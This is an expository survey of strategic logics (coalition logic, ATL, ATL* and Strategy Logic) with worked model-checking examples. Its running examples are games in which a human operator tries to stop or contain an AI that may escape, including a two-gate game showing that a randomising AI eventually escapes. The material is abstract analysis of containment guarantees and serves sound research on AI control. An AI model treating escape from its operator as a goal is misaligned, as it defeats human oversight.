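# Strategic Logics for Stating What AI Agents and Coalitions Can Guarantee Against Others

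## Games, strategies and temporal goals

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what an agent, or a group of agents, can bring about whatever the other agents do. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a robot, a program on a network or a country with a vote. A typical statement is "the operator can make sure that the machine never leaves the site". Such a statement is either true or false in a given mathematical model of the situation, and for many of these languages a computer can work out which. Philosophers interested in ability wrote some of the first strategic logics. The best-known one comes from computer scientists who wanted to prove that programs behave properly when other programs, or people, interfere with them.

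### A game between an operator and an AI

A game with two agents, a human operator and an AI system, can illustrate most of the basic ideas. The game has three states (running, stopped and escaped) and starts in running. In each round played in the running state, the operator either waits or stops the system, and the AI either works or leaves. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The two choices together determine the next state.

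| In state *running* | AI works | AI leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator waits** | running | escaped |
| **Operator stops** | stopped | stopped |

Stopped and escaped are permanent. Once the game reaches either of them, nobody has a real choice left and the state repeats forever.

A state is a snapshot of everything relevant to what can happen next. A run is an infinite sequence of states that the rules allow, such as running, running, stopped, stopped and so on. Runs are infinite so that they can describe systems that are not meant to finish. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, complained that the classical theory of correctness covered only programs that start, compute something and finish, whereas halting is abnormal for an operating system. He argued that correctness comes down to two notions. Some properties must always hold, such as two programs never being in their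 critical sections (the parts of the code that must not overlap) at once. Others must eventually come about, such as the system granting every request.

Four temporal operators express properties of this kind. φ and ψ stand for any statement that can be true or false along a run, and ¬ means "not".

- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- F φ: φ is true eventually, now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ is true always, from now on.
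- φ U ψ: φ is true until ψ is, and ψ does come true at some point.

On the run above, F stopped, G ¬escaped and running U stopped are all true, and X stopped is false because the second state is still running. On a run that stays in running forever, running U stopped is false because U requires stopped to become true eventually. The operators can also be nested, so Pnueli's requirement on operating systems can be written as G(request → F granted), "always, if there is a request, then eventually the system grants it".

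### Why "the system never does X" is not enough

For a program that runs undisturbed, "the system never escapes" means that G ¬escaped is true on every run. An engineer might also ask whether it is true on at least one run. These two questions suit what *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) calls a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state. An open system's behaviour also depends on what its environment does, and for open systems the paper adds the question of whether the system can make its choices so that the property holds whatever the environment does.

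The running game is an open system from either agent's side, and there the two questions about runs turn out to be nearly useless.

| Goal | True on every run? | True on some run? | Can the operator make sure of it? | Can the AI make sure of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escaped (G ¬escaped) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Eventually stopped (F stopped) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Running forever (G running) | no | yes | no | no |
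| Eventually escaped (F escaped) | no | yes | no | no |

The answers about runs are the same in every row, and the answers about who can make sure of what are not. The operator prevents escape by stopping the system in the first round. The AI can also prevent it, by always working. Neither can keep the system running forever, since the other may end it at any time, and the AI cannot be certain of escaping, because the operator may stop it before it gets a second chance. (The claim in the operator's column of the first row is what alternating-time temporal logic, the language of Alur and colleagues, writes as ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped.)

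The gap mattered in an earlier verification of the Gigamax cache-coherence protocol, a set of rules for processors that share memory, which Alur and colleagues discuss. One requirement was that no processor should be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The verifiers' formula was true if, at every point, all the processors *could* cooperate to let the blocked one read and write. This is much weaker than what such a protocol should guarantee, that the processor can access its memory even if the others do not help.

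Two games can even have the same runs and still differ in what each player can guarantee. In another example from Alur and colleagues, a process sets a variable x and its environment sets a variable y, each true or false. In one version, the environment chooses y independently at each step. In the other, it can base y on the value x is about to take. Both versions allow the same sequences of values, but the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second.

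The same change makes a large difference to the operator. If the operator could see the AI's choice in each round before responding, no new runs would become possible, but the operator could let the AI work until it tries to leave and stop it in that round. In the game as first described, the operator must stop the AI at once to be sure it never leaves, and so gets no work from it.

### Concurrent game structures and coalitions

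The game in the table is an example of a concurrent game structure. Such a structure consists of a set of players, a set of states, a list of the basic facts true in each state, at least one available action for each player in each state, and a rule that takes a state and one action per player and returns the next state. The example game has two players and three states. Each player has two actions in the state *running*, which makes four combinations, and each of the two permanent states has one combination, so the game has six transitions.

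The rule returns exactly one next state. *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* (2023) points out that a modeller can represent chance by adding a fictitious player, "nature", whose moves determine whatever the real agents leave open.

Turn-based games are a special case in which each state gives only one player more than one action. Alur and colleagues model a railway crossing this way. A train asks to enter, the controller grants, denies or delays the request, and a train with permission may still turn it down. The controller can keep the train out forever but cannot force it in. In turn-based games, for the goals that these logics express, if one side cannot prevent an outcome, the other side can bring it about. This does not always hold when players move simultaneously. Suppose two players each pick the number 1 or 2, and p is true if the numbers match.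 The second player has no pick that ensures a mismatch, so it cannot prevent p, but the first player has no pick that ensures a match either.

A coalition is any group of agents, possibly one or none, that can coordinate its choices. *Logic-based specification and verification of multi-agent systems* (Goranko, 2024) describes two robots, Yin and Yang, that push a trolley along tracks in opposite directions with equal force. Two positions are exceptions, where a joint push sends the trolley to its goal. At those positions, neither robot has an action that gets the trolley to the goal by itself, but the coalition of both has a joint action that does.

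A coalition can have the power to block a decision without the power to force it through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the example of the Council of the early European Economic Community, in which France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes, so the three large countries could pass one without anybody else. France and Belgium together could block any such proposal, since the other countries had only eleven votes, but they could not pass one by themselves. Luxembourg's vote could never decide the outcome, because the other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, and one more vote could not raise a failing total to twelve.

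### Strategies and memory

A strategy is a plan that fixes what an agent does in every situation that may arise, including situations that the plan itself makes unlikely. The modeller chooses how much a strategy may depend on the past. With *perfect recall*, a strategy assigns an action to each history, which is a finite sequence of states so far. A *memoryless* strategy assigns an action to each state, so the agent does the same thing whenever it returns to that state.

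A memoryless operator in the running game has only two strategies: stop whenever the state is running, which ends the game in the first round, or never stop. An operator with perfect recall can count rounds, so it has infinitely many strategies, such as "wait three times, then stop".

Whether agents have memory affects what they can achieve. Suppose the operator and the AI, acting together, want the system to run for at least one more round and eventually be stopped. They can do this easily with memory but not without it, because a memoryless operator either stops the system immediately or never does. Goranko sets a similar exercise with the goal Fp ∧ Fq, "eventually p and eventually q". One solution is a robot in a corridor with a door on each side, where p is true in the left room and q in the right, and both rooms lead back to the corridor. A memoryless robot takes the same door every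 time, so it never enters the other room.

Often, though, memory makes no difference. Alur and colleagues note that memoryless strategies suffice when the goal is a single temporal operator applied to a property of states. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) adds that they suffice for optimal play in several well-studied kinds of two-player game, and are easy to understand and implement. If the structure is finite and everyone can see its state, a player who can achieve a more complicated goal can do so with finite memory. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) studies these strategies because many games have a winning strategy but no memoryless one, while unlimited memory makes some questions computationally very hard to answer, or impossible once agents lack information.

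Model checking answers these questions by using an algorithm to decide whether a given formula is true in a given model. In the uses that *An introduction to model checking* (2008) considers, the model represents a system and the formula a property that the system should have. Goranko separates the local version of the problem, which concerns one state, from the global version, which asks for all the states where the formula is true. For "the operator can make sure that the system never escapes", the global answer in the example game is the two states "running" and "stopped". The result depends on the table being accurate. If the real AI had a further option, such as delaying the stop signal, a correct proof about this game would establish nothing about that system.

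### Preferences, dominance and equilibrium

Nothing so far depends on what anybody wants. In these logics a "goal" is just the formula in question, so asking whether the operator can guarantee it does not imply that the operator wants it. To predict what agents *will* do, the model needs preferences, usually in the form of numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games* (Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga, 2015) uses the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

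| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A dominant strategy gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, whatever the other players choose. Defecting is dominant for player 1 because it yields 5 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The game is symmetric, so defecting is also dominant for player 2.

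A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium here is for both players to defect. Each then gets 1, and a player who switched to cooperation would get 0.

Dominance and guarantees both consider everything the other players might do, but a dominant strategy need not guarantee a high payoff. Defecting is player 1's best reply to anything player 2 does, yet it guarantees player 1 a payoff of only 1. The coalition of both players can guarantee 3 each, which neither can do alone.

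An equilibrium guarantees even less. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left, and also if both keep right, so neither choice is a dominant strategy. A driver who rationally keeps left will still crash if the other keeps right. An equilibrium is therefore a reason to expect a result only if there is also reason to expect the other agent to play its equilibrium strategy.

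### What counts as being able

Bulling and colleagues also describe a prisoner, Frank, who has the key to his cell and the passwords for both exits. A wrong password gets him arrested. An internal guard, Charlie, can see him leaving, and at the moment Frank gives the password, Charlie either keeps quiet or raises the alarm. Frank has bribed Charlie. The question is whether Frank can escape.

If ability means success against anything the others might do, Frank is not able to get out, because Charlie may take the money and raise the alarm anyway. Bulling and colleagues adopt this reading and treat everyone outside the coalition as a single adversary. The advantage is that we don't have to guess Charlie's motives. *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* calls this reading "a rather narrow and extreme perspective", because real agents mostly pursue their own aims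 and seldom set out to thwart someone else's. For example, if Charlie wants the next instalment of the bribe, Frank will probably get out.

The passwords raise a separate difficulty. Suppose Charlie is certain to keep quiet, but Frank has mixed up which password belongs to which guard. One of the passwords would still get him through the door in front of him, but he doesn't know which. It seems odd to say he is able to escape just because a lucky guess would work.

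Jamroga and Bulling showed in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability* that the definition of ability affects which general laws about games are true, so a principle that is safe to reason with under one definition can fail under another.

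## Guarantees against every possible opponent: coalition logic and ATL

The best-known strategic logics use the strict definition of ability, under which agents can achieve something only if they can succeed whatever the others do. By this definition, Frank cannot get out of his cell. Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, built a logic on this definition for single rounds of a game. Alur and colleagues built one for games that go on forever, called alternating-time temporal logic (ATL).

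One argument for such a strict definition is that its guarantees still hold when new components are added. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component can ensure by itself that some event eventually happens, it can still do so after an engineer connects it to other components, because the guarantee already covered anything they might do. The claim that the event happens on *some* run may no longer hold, since a new component may block that run.

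### Coalition logic

Simple logics of action describe each agent separately by listing the states it can bring about. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, objects that these lists don't determine the next state when agent 1 acts to bring about one state and agent 2 simultaneously acts to bring about another. Pauly therefore attaches a game to every state, so that the actions of all the agents together determine the next state, as in a concurrent game structure.

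Coalition logic adds formulas of the form [C]φ to propositional logic. This formula means that the coalition C has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the agents outside C do. In the running state of the operator's game, [operator]stopped is true and [AI]escaped is false.

Pauly borrows an example about marriage to show how such abilities relate. Angelina may marry Edwin, marry the judge or stay single, and any marriage requires both parties' consent. Angelina can ensure that she stays single. Edwin can ensure only that she does not marry him, and she may still marry the judge. Angelina and Edwin together can ensure that they marry each other.

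Five principles, propositional reasoning, and a rule for replacing statements with equivalent ones are enough to derive every formula of coalition logic that is true in all such games. ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, ⊥ for a contradiction, N for the coalition of all agents, and ∅ for the coalition with no members.

- [C]⊤: every coalition can ensure what is true anyway.
- ¬[C]⊥: no coalition can ensure a contradiction.
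- [C](φ ∧ ψ) → [C]φ: a coalition that can ensure two things at once can ensure either of them.
- ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ: if φ is possible, all agents together can ensure it. The empty coalition makes no choices, so it can "ensure" only what will happen whatever anybody does.
- ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common: two separate coalitions can combine what they can do. This principle is called superadditivity.

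Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, gives a list without the third principle. The other four do not imply it, so a complete list has to include it. (Pauly builds it into his definition of an ability.)

To prove superadditivity, suppose C has a joint action that makes φ true whatever the others do, and D has one that makes ψ true whatever the others do. Since no agent belongs to both coalitions, C and D can carry out both actions together. C's action makes φ true whatever the members of D do, and ψ comes true for the same reason.

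In the running game, the operator can ensure by waiting that the next state is not *stopped*, and the AI can ensure by working that it is not *escaped*. By superadditivity, they can together keep the system running for another round, which neither can ensure alone. Superadditivity requires that the two coalitions have no common members, because a single agent may be able to ensure either of two incompatible outcomes. For example, the operator can ensure that the system stops in the next round and can also ensure that it does not, but cannot ensure both at once.

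Two further laws follow. If C can ensure φ, the remaining agents cannot ensure ¬φ, because otherwise all agents together could ensure a contradiction. A coalition also never loses an ability by gaining members. Pauly offers an apparent counterexample to the second law, a team of football-playing robots that can no longer win once a broken robot joins it and blocks the goal they are shooting at. He adds that a different model may remove the violation. For example, if the model counts the broken robot as an agent from the start, the team without it never had a guarantee of winning, because the robot could have blocked the goal anyway.

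#### Why the usual distribution law fails

Most logics of necessity and knowledge include a distribution law, which says that if φ and "φ implies ψ" are both necessary, then so is ψ. The corresponding law for ability would be [C](φ → ψ) → ([C]φ → [C]ψ). It fails in the running example when φ is "the system has not been stopped" and ψ is "the system is running".

- The operator can ensure φ, by waiting.
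- The operator can ensure φ → ψ, by stopping the system, which makes φ false and the implication trivially true.
- The operator cannot ensure ψ, because the AI may leave if the operator waits.

The two abilities require different actions, and the operator can take only one. Wang gives this as the general reason why the law fails. The law would hold for the empty coalition, whose only action is to do nothing.

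#### Assumptions behind the axioms

*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three assumptions in the models: every coalition always has an available joint action, separate coalitions can always combine their available actions, and a joint action by all agents always has a unique outcome. It then gives a complete logic that makes none of these assumptions.

Superadditivity depends on the assumption about combining actions, which is not always natural. Two people may each be able to pick up the only key on a table, but they cannot both pick it up. In a concurrent game structure, the modeller must specify what happens if both try. If neither gets the key, then neither can guarantee getting it, and if one of them always gets it, only that person can. The modeller can always specify an outcome, but the choice affects who can guarantee what.

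Pauly claimed that any assignment of powers to coalitions that satisfies conditions matching the five principles comes from some game. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini later showed that this requires a further condition if there are infinitely many outcomes. In a game, there is a smallest set of outcomes that the empty coalition can guarantee (the set of everything that can happen), and Pauly's conditions do not ensure that such a set exists. Coalition logic cannot express the difference, so its axioms remain complete.

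### ATL and ATL*

ATL replaces the single next step with goals about whole runs. Besides basic facts and combinations with "not" and "or", it has three kinds of formula:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ: A can ensure that φ is true at the next step. This says the same as [A]φ.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ: A can ensure that φ is always true.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ: A can ensure that φ is true until ψ is.

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⊤ U φ.

Such a formula is true in a state if A has a choice of strategies, one for each member, for which *every* run they allow from that state meets the goal. The strategies leave the other agents' actions open, so they allow one run for each way the others might behave.

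The two questions that suit closed systems correspond to the smallest and largest coalitions. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that ψ is true on every run, and ⟨⟨operator, AI⟩⟩ψ means that ψ is true on at least one run, because the two players together can pick any run.

Formulas can contain other formulas about ability. For the railway crossing, Alur and colleagues write the requirement

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((outside ∧ ¬granted) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside).

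In words, whatever anyone does, whenever the train is outside without permission, the controller can keep it outside forever. No formula that quantifies only over all runs or some run can express this.

ATL requires each temporal operator to come directly after its own ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. ATL* drops this restriction. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F G ¬request ∨ G F granted) means that agent a can ensure that requests eventually stop for good or the system grants requests infinitely often. Alur and colleagues note that ATL cannot express this condition. Model checking is much harder for ATL* than for ATL.

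#### How much the opponent may know

In *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2016) define truth in ATL through a debate in which one player, Eloise, defends a formula and another, Abelard, attacks it. When they reach a formula that begins with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, Eloise chooses actions for the members of A, Abelard then chooses actions for everyone else, and these actions determine the next state. A formula is true if Eloise has a winning strategy in the debate. The paper proves that this definition agrees with the standard one.

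In this version, Abelard chooses after seeing Eloise's move, even though the agents in the model act simultaneously. A guarantee in ATL must therefore hold even against opponents who know each of the coalition's moves before choosing their own.

It also shows that a question about "always" can be settled without following an infinite run. In one version of the debate, whoever must end an "until" or "always" argument first announces a time limit, which shrinks every round. For a finite structure such as the running game, the limit can be an ordinary whole number.

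#### Ruling out some opponents

Worst-case opponents may do things that no real opponent would. In the railway example, the train cannot ensure that it ever enters the crossing, because the controller might refuse every request. Alur and colleagues address this with fairness constraints, which exclude certain infinite patterns of behaviour without specifying what the agent wants.

Whether the train can ensure entry depends on the kind of fairness assumed of the controller. Suppose the controller must eventually grant a request if the train waits for an answer without interruption. This does not help the train, because the controller can keep denying the request, and each denial interrupts the waiting by sending the train back to ask again. The train can ensure entry under a stronger constraint, that the controller grants infinitely many requests if it has infinitely many opportunities to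 grant one.

### The algorithm on the running game

ATL model checking relies on one operation, which Alur and colleagues call Pre. Given a coalition A and a set of states, Pre returns the states from which A can force the next state to be in that set. These are the states where A has a joint action whose possible results all lie in the set.

For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, the algorithm starts with the states where φ is true. It then repeatedly removes every state from which A cannot force the next state to be in the current set, until no more states can be removed. This works because A can keep φ true forever exactly if φ is true now and A can force a next state from which it can again keep φ true forever.

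For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, the algorithm instead starts with the states where φ is true and keeps adding states from which A can force the game into the current set. For φ U ψ, it starts with the states where ψ is true and adds such states only if φ is true in them. Both procedures end because there are finitely many states.

The table shows the set of states at each stage for four formulas.

| Formula | Start | After one pass | After two passes |
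|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped | running, stopped | running, stopped | |
| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G running | running | none | none |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F escaped | escaped | escaped | |
| ⟨⟨operator, AI⟩⟩F escaped | escaped | running, escaped | running, escaped |

**Can the operator make sure that the system never escapes?** The starting set is *running* and *stopped*. Once in *stopped*, the game stays there. From *running*, the operator can keep the game in the set by choosing to stop. The algorithm removes neither state, so the formula is true in both. Stopping is the only action that works in *running*, so any strategy that guarantees this goal stops the system immediately.

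**Can the operator keep the system running forever?** The starting set contains only *running*. If the operator stops the system, the game leaves the set. If the operator waits, the AI may leave, which also takes the game out of the set. The algorithm therefore removes *running*, so the formula is not true in any state.

**Can the AI make sure that it escapes?** The algorithm starts from the set *escaped*. The AI cannot force the game from *running* into this set, because the operator may choose to stop. The algorithm therefore adds no states, and the formula is false in *running*.

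**Can the operator and the AI together bring about an escape?** Now the algorithm can pick both actions. If the operator waits and the AI leaves, the game moves from *running* to *escaped*, so the algorithm adds *running*. This formula is true in *running* and the previous one is false there, so the AI can escape, but only if the operator waits.

The algorithm evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. It first finds the states where the innermost formula is true, then treats that formula as a basic fact that holds in exactly those states.

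### Inability is weaker than the other side's ability

The formula ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F escaped means that the AI cannot force an escape, but it does not imply that anyone can prevent one. The operator can prevent one in the running game because the AI's choice matters only if the operator waits. The game therefore works like a turn-based one in which the operator moves first, and in a turn-based game, if one side cannot ensure a goal, the other side can ensure that the goal fails.

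The next example has two gates instead of a stop button. In each round, the operator guards the north gate or the south gate while the AI tries one of them. If the AI tries the unguarded gate, it escapes. Otherwise the system keeps running and they play another round.

| | AI tries north | AI tries south |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator guards north** | running | escaped |
| **Operator guards south** | escaped | running |

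The operator cannot ensure that the AI never escapes, because whichever gate the operator plans to guard each time, the AI might try the other one. The AI cannot ensure that it escapes either, because the operator might guard the right gate every time. So ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped and ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F escaped are both false.

Each round has the structure of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. Wang uses that game to prove that "C is unable to ensure φ" does not imply "the others can ensure ¬φ". C is unable to ensure φ if the others have a reply that defeats each of C's actions, but to ensure ¬φ the others need a single action that defeats all of them.

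Pauly's terms for this difference come from social choice theory. A coalition is α-effective for a set of outcomes if it has a single action that leads to one of them whatever the others do. It is β-effective if, for each thing the others might do, it has a reply that leads to one of them. The operator is β-effective but not α-effective for preventing an escape in the next round, since the right gate to guard depends on which gate the AI tries. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ expresses α-effectiveness. Alur and colleagues also write Aψ for "A cannot avoid ψ", which is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ.

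An engineer who wants to know whether an operator can contain an AI should therefore check ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped directly. Checking that ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F escaped is false is not enough. It is false in the game with two gates, yet an AI that chose gates at random would eventually escape with probability 1, whatever the operator did. ATL misses this because it cannot express probabilities.

Two agents may also be unable to ensure a goal separately but able to ensure it together. In Wang's example, each agent has two actions, and the goal comes about only if both choose the same particular action, like two people who must each turn a key. Inability carries over only from larger groups to the smaller groups within them, so if the pair cannot ensure the goal, neither member can.

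### Does a strategy still bind inside a nested formula?

Consider the claim that the operator and the AI can keep the system running forever, with the operator able to stop it at any point:

⟨⟨operator, AI⟩⟩G(running ∧ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped).

The only way to keep the system running forever is for the operator always to wait and the AI always to work. The question is whether, in the inner formula, the operator still counts as able to stop the system while following that strategy.

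Under Alur and colleagues' definition, the answer is yes. The inner ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ considers all the operator's strategies, as if nobody had chosen anything yet. Strategies are therefore *revocable*, and the formula is true in *running*.

On the *irrevocable* reading, the operator's strategy stays in force. An operator committed to waiting forever cannot stop the system in the next round, so the formula is false. *Value Coalition Logic* (Wang, 2026) lists irrevocable strategies among the many later variations on the basic notion of ability, along with logics in which a group's abilities depend on its members' commitments.

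Both readings are reasonable. The revocable reading fits a human operator who has so far decided to wait but can change her mind. When people say that she "can still stop it", they normally mean that she could if she chose to. But a strategy may also be a piece of software, and the other reading fits that case better. Alur and colleagues suggest thinking of a strategy as a controller that runs alongside the system and makes sure that the system follows it. If an engineer installs a controller that always waits, the resulting system never stops, and it would be odd to say that it can.

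The revocable reading also loses information about *other* agents' strategies. In the ATL* formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G running, whatever strategy the AI has chosen is dropped when the inner formula is evaluated under the standard definition, and the AI is treated as an opponent again. The AI may then leave, so the formula is false, and the outer ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩ makes no difference. The formula therefore doesn't express the claim "the AI has a way of behaving that would let the operator keep the system running forever", which is true here because the AI could always work.

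*Strategy contexts* are a compromise in which each agent keeps its chosen strategy until an inner formula lets that agent choose again. If the inner formula names only the operator, the operator may choose a new strategy while the AI remains bound to its own.

| Formula, in *running* | Revocable (ATL, ATL*) | Irrevocable | Strategy contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨operator, AI⟩⟩G(running ∧ ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X stopped) | true | false | true |
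| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G running | false | true | true |

The two readings differ only when one ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ occurs inside another, so they agree on all four formulas in the algorithm's table. The main advantage of the revocable reading is computational. If earlier choices never bind, the truth of an inner formula depends only on the current state, so the algorithm can replace the formula with the set of states where it is true. If strategies stay in force, an inner formula can be true in a state under one strategy and false there under another, so evaluating formulas from the inside out is no longer enough.

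## Strategies that can be named and compared: Strategy Logic

The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped implies that the operator has a strategy for preventing escape but gives that strategy no name, so nothing else in the formula can refer to it. As a result, ATL and ATL* have no way to express three kinds of claim:

- Two agents use the same strategy.
- One strategy does at least as well as another, whatever the other agents do.
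- A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The test holds the AI's strategy fixed while the operator tries others, which the revocable strategies of ATL* do not allow.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced Strategy Logic, a logic with variables for strategies, in 2007. In their notation, ∃x∀y ψ(x, y) means that player 1 has a strategy x such that, for every strategy y of player 2, the run that x and y produce satisfies ψ. Their logic covers two players who take turns. In *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), Mogavero, Murano and colleagues object that its players cannot share a strategy, and that one player cannot change strategy during a run unless the other does too. Mogavero, Murano and Vardi had proposed a more general logic in 2010, for any number of agents who move simultaneously. "Strategy Logic", or SL, now usually means this version.

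### Quantifiers and bindings

SL adds three constructions to the temporal operators:

- ∃x φ: there is a strategy x for which φ is true.
- ∀x φ: φ is true for every strategy x.
- (a, x)φ: φ is true if agent a follows strategy x. This is a *binding*.

The ATL formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ¬escaped becomes

∃x ∀y (operator, x)(AI, y) G ¬escaped.

Strategy Logic evaluates a formula using a list with one entry for each variable and each agent. A quantifier puts a strategy in a variable's entry, and the binding (a, x) copies x's strategy into a's entry. Once every agent has a strategy, only one run is possible, and the temporal operators describe that run. An agent keeps its strategy until another binding replaces it, as with the strategy contexts described earlier.

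In standard SL, a strategy that an agent adopts partway through a run takes the earlier rounds into account. Suppose z is the strategy "wait three times, then stop". If the operator switches to z after five rounds of waiting, z prescribes stopping immediately, because more than three rounds have already passed. One could instead restart the count at the switch. Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017), in *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, note that either choice may suit some applications, but only the standard one keeps model checking decidable.

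The order of the quantifiers can change whether a formula is true. In the game with two gates, ∃x ∀y (operator, x)(AI, y) G ¬escaped is false, but swapping the quantifiers to ∀y ∃x makes it true. This is the difference between α- and β-effectiveness, applied to whole runs.

### One strategy against another

SL can express dominance by using the same opponent strategy in two bindings:

∃x ∀z ∀y ((operator, z)(AI, y) X running → (operator, x)(AI, y) X running).

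In words, the operator has a strategy x such that, if any alternative z would keep the system running for another round against a given AI strategy, x would too. This is true in the running game, where x is to wait. If the AI works, waiting keeps the system running, and if the AI leaves, nothing the operator does can keep it running. So waiting is dominant for this goal, although ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X running is false. An auction designer needs the same kind of formula to require that no bidder does better by lying.

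### The equilibrium formula

A Nash equilibrium depends on what each agent wants. Suppose the operator wants the system never to escape, and the AI wants never to be stopped and is indifferent between working and leaving. Mogavero and colleagues' general formula, applied to these two goals, is

∃x ∃y (operator, x)(AI, y) [((∃z (operator, z) G ¬escaped) → G ¬escaped) ∧ ((∃z (AI, z) G ¬stopped) → G ¬stopped)].

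The formula means that the operator has a strategy x and the AI has a strategy y such that x prevents escape against y if any operator strategy does, and y avoids being stopped against x if any AI strategy does. The inner binding (operator, z) replaces only the operator's strategy, so the AI still follows y.

The formula is true in the running game, and two outcomes are possible in equilibrium.

- **The operator stops the system in the first round.** The operator's goal is met. The AI's is not, but no other strategy would help it.
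- **The operator always waits and the AI always works.** Both goals are met, so neither agent can gain by changing.

No other outcome is an equilibrium. If the AI escapes, the operator would have done better by stopping it at the start. If the operator waits for a few rounds and then stops it, the AI would have done better by escaping in the first round.

The second equilibrium is fragile because the AI could leave at any time and still never be stopped, and the operator would then lose. Mogavero and colleagues exclude such cases by defining a *stability profile*, in which no agent can spoil another's success by switching to a strategy that gives itself the same result. SL can express this too, and in the running game only the equilibrium with an immediate stop meets the condition. Mogavero and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma that repeats for as long as both prisoners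 stay silent. Permanent silence is an equilibrium because both remain free, but either could testify, still go free, and send the other to jail. The equilibrium in which both testify at once and go to jail is stable.

Some games have no equilibrium of this kind. With two gates, if the AI wants to escape and the operator wants to prevent it, one of them always loses, and the loser could have won by replying differently to the other's fixed plan. Mogavero and colleagues find that rock-paper-scissors, repeated until somebody wins, has no such equilibrium either. Their formula covers only strategies without random choices and goals that an agent either achieves or does not.

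### Shared strategies

To require that two agents use the same strategy, we bind both to one variable. For agents α, β and γ,

∃x ∀z (α, x)(β, x)(γ, z) G ¬fail

means that α and β can avoid failure by following a common strategy, whatever γ does. This is useful when the agents are copies of one program. The first Strategy Logic could not express it, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2012), in *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic*, give the strategy-stealing argument about board games such as Hex as an example of what it therefore missed. The argument is that if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player cannot have one.

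*First-Order Coalition Logic* (Catta, Galimullin and Murano, 2025) uses two small games to show that coalition logic cannot express some claims about agents sharing an action. Two agents each choose action *a* or *b*. In the first game, they move to a new state if their choices match, and in the second, if their choices differ. In both games, neither agent alone can force or prevent the move, and the two together can do either, so coalition logic cannot distinguish the games. But the claim "there is an action that leads to the new state if both agents take it" is true only in the first.

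The second game is the first with one agent's actions renamed, so a claim about sharing a strategy depends on which actions of different agents the modeller treats as the same. The choice is obvious for two identical robots, but "the same strategy" has no meaning for the operator and the AI until the modeller decides, say, that waiting corresponds to working.

### What the fragments forbid

SL is hard to check by computer because its formulas can freely mix quantifiers, bindings and temporal operators, so researchers study restricted fragments of it. The restrictions concern *goals*, each of which is a binding for every agent followed by a temporal formula, such as (operator, x)(AI, y) G ¬escaped. Each fragment in the table keeps the restrictions of the ones above it.

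| Fragment | What it forbids | What it can still express |
|---|---|---|
| Nested-goal | Quantifying over some strategies in a formula while taking others from outside it | A fallback strategy fixed in advance |
| Boolean-goal | Putting one goal inside another if the same block of quantifiers covers both | Dominance and Nash equilibrium |
| One-goal | Two or more goals under the same block of quantifiers | Guarantees with quantifiers in any order, and shared strategies |
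| Simple-goal | More than one temporal operator in a goal | The same, for goals such as F stopped |

The first restriction is the hardest to picture. Here is a formula of full SL about an operator who can always stop the system:

∃x ∃y (operator, x)(AI, y) G(running ∧ ∃z (operator, z) X stopped).

The inner part chooses z afresh at each moment but takes the AI's strategy y from outside. Nested-goal SL forbids this. It does allow a version with z at the front:

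∃x ∃y ∃z (operator, x)(AI, y) G(running ∧ (operator, z)(AI, y) X stopped).

Now the operator must have, from the start, a single emergency strategy that she could switch to at any time. Both formulas are true in the running game, where "always stop" serves as z. Boolean-goal SL also excludes the second formula, because the goal with z is nested inside the goal with x.

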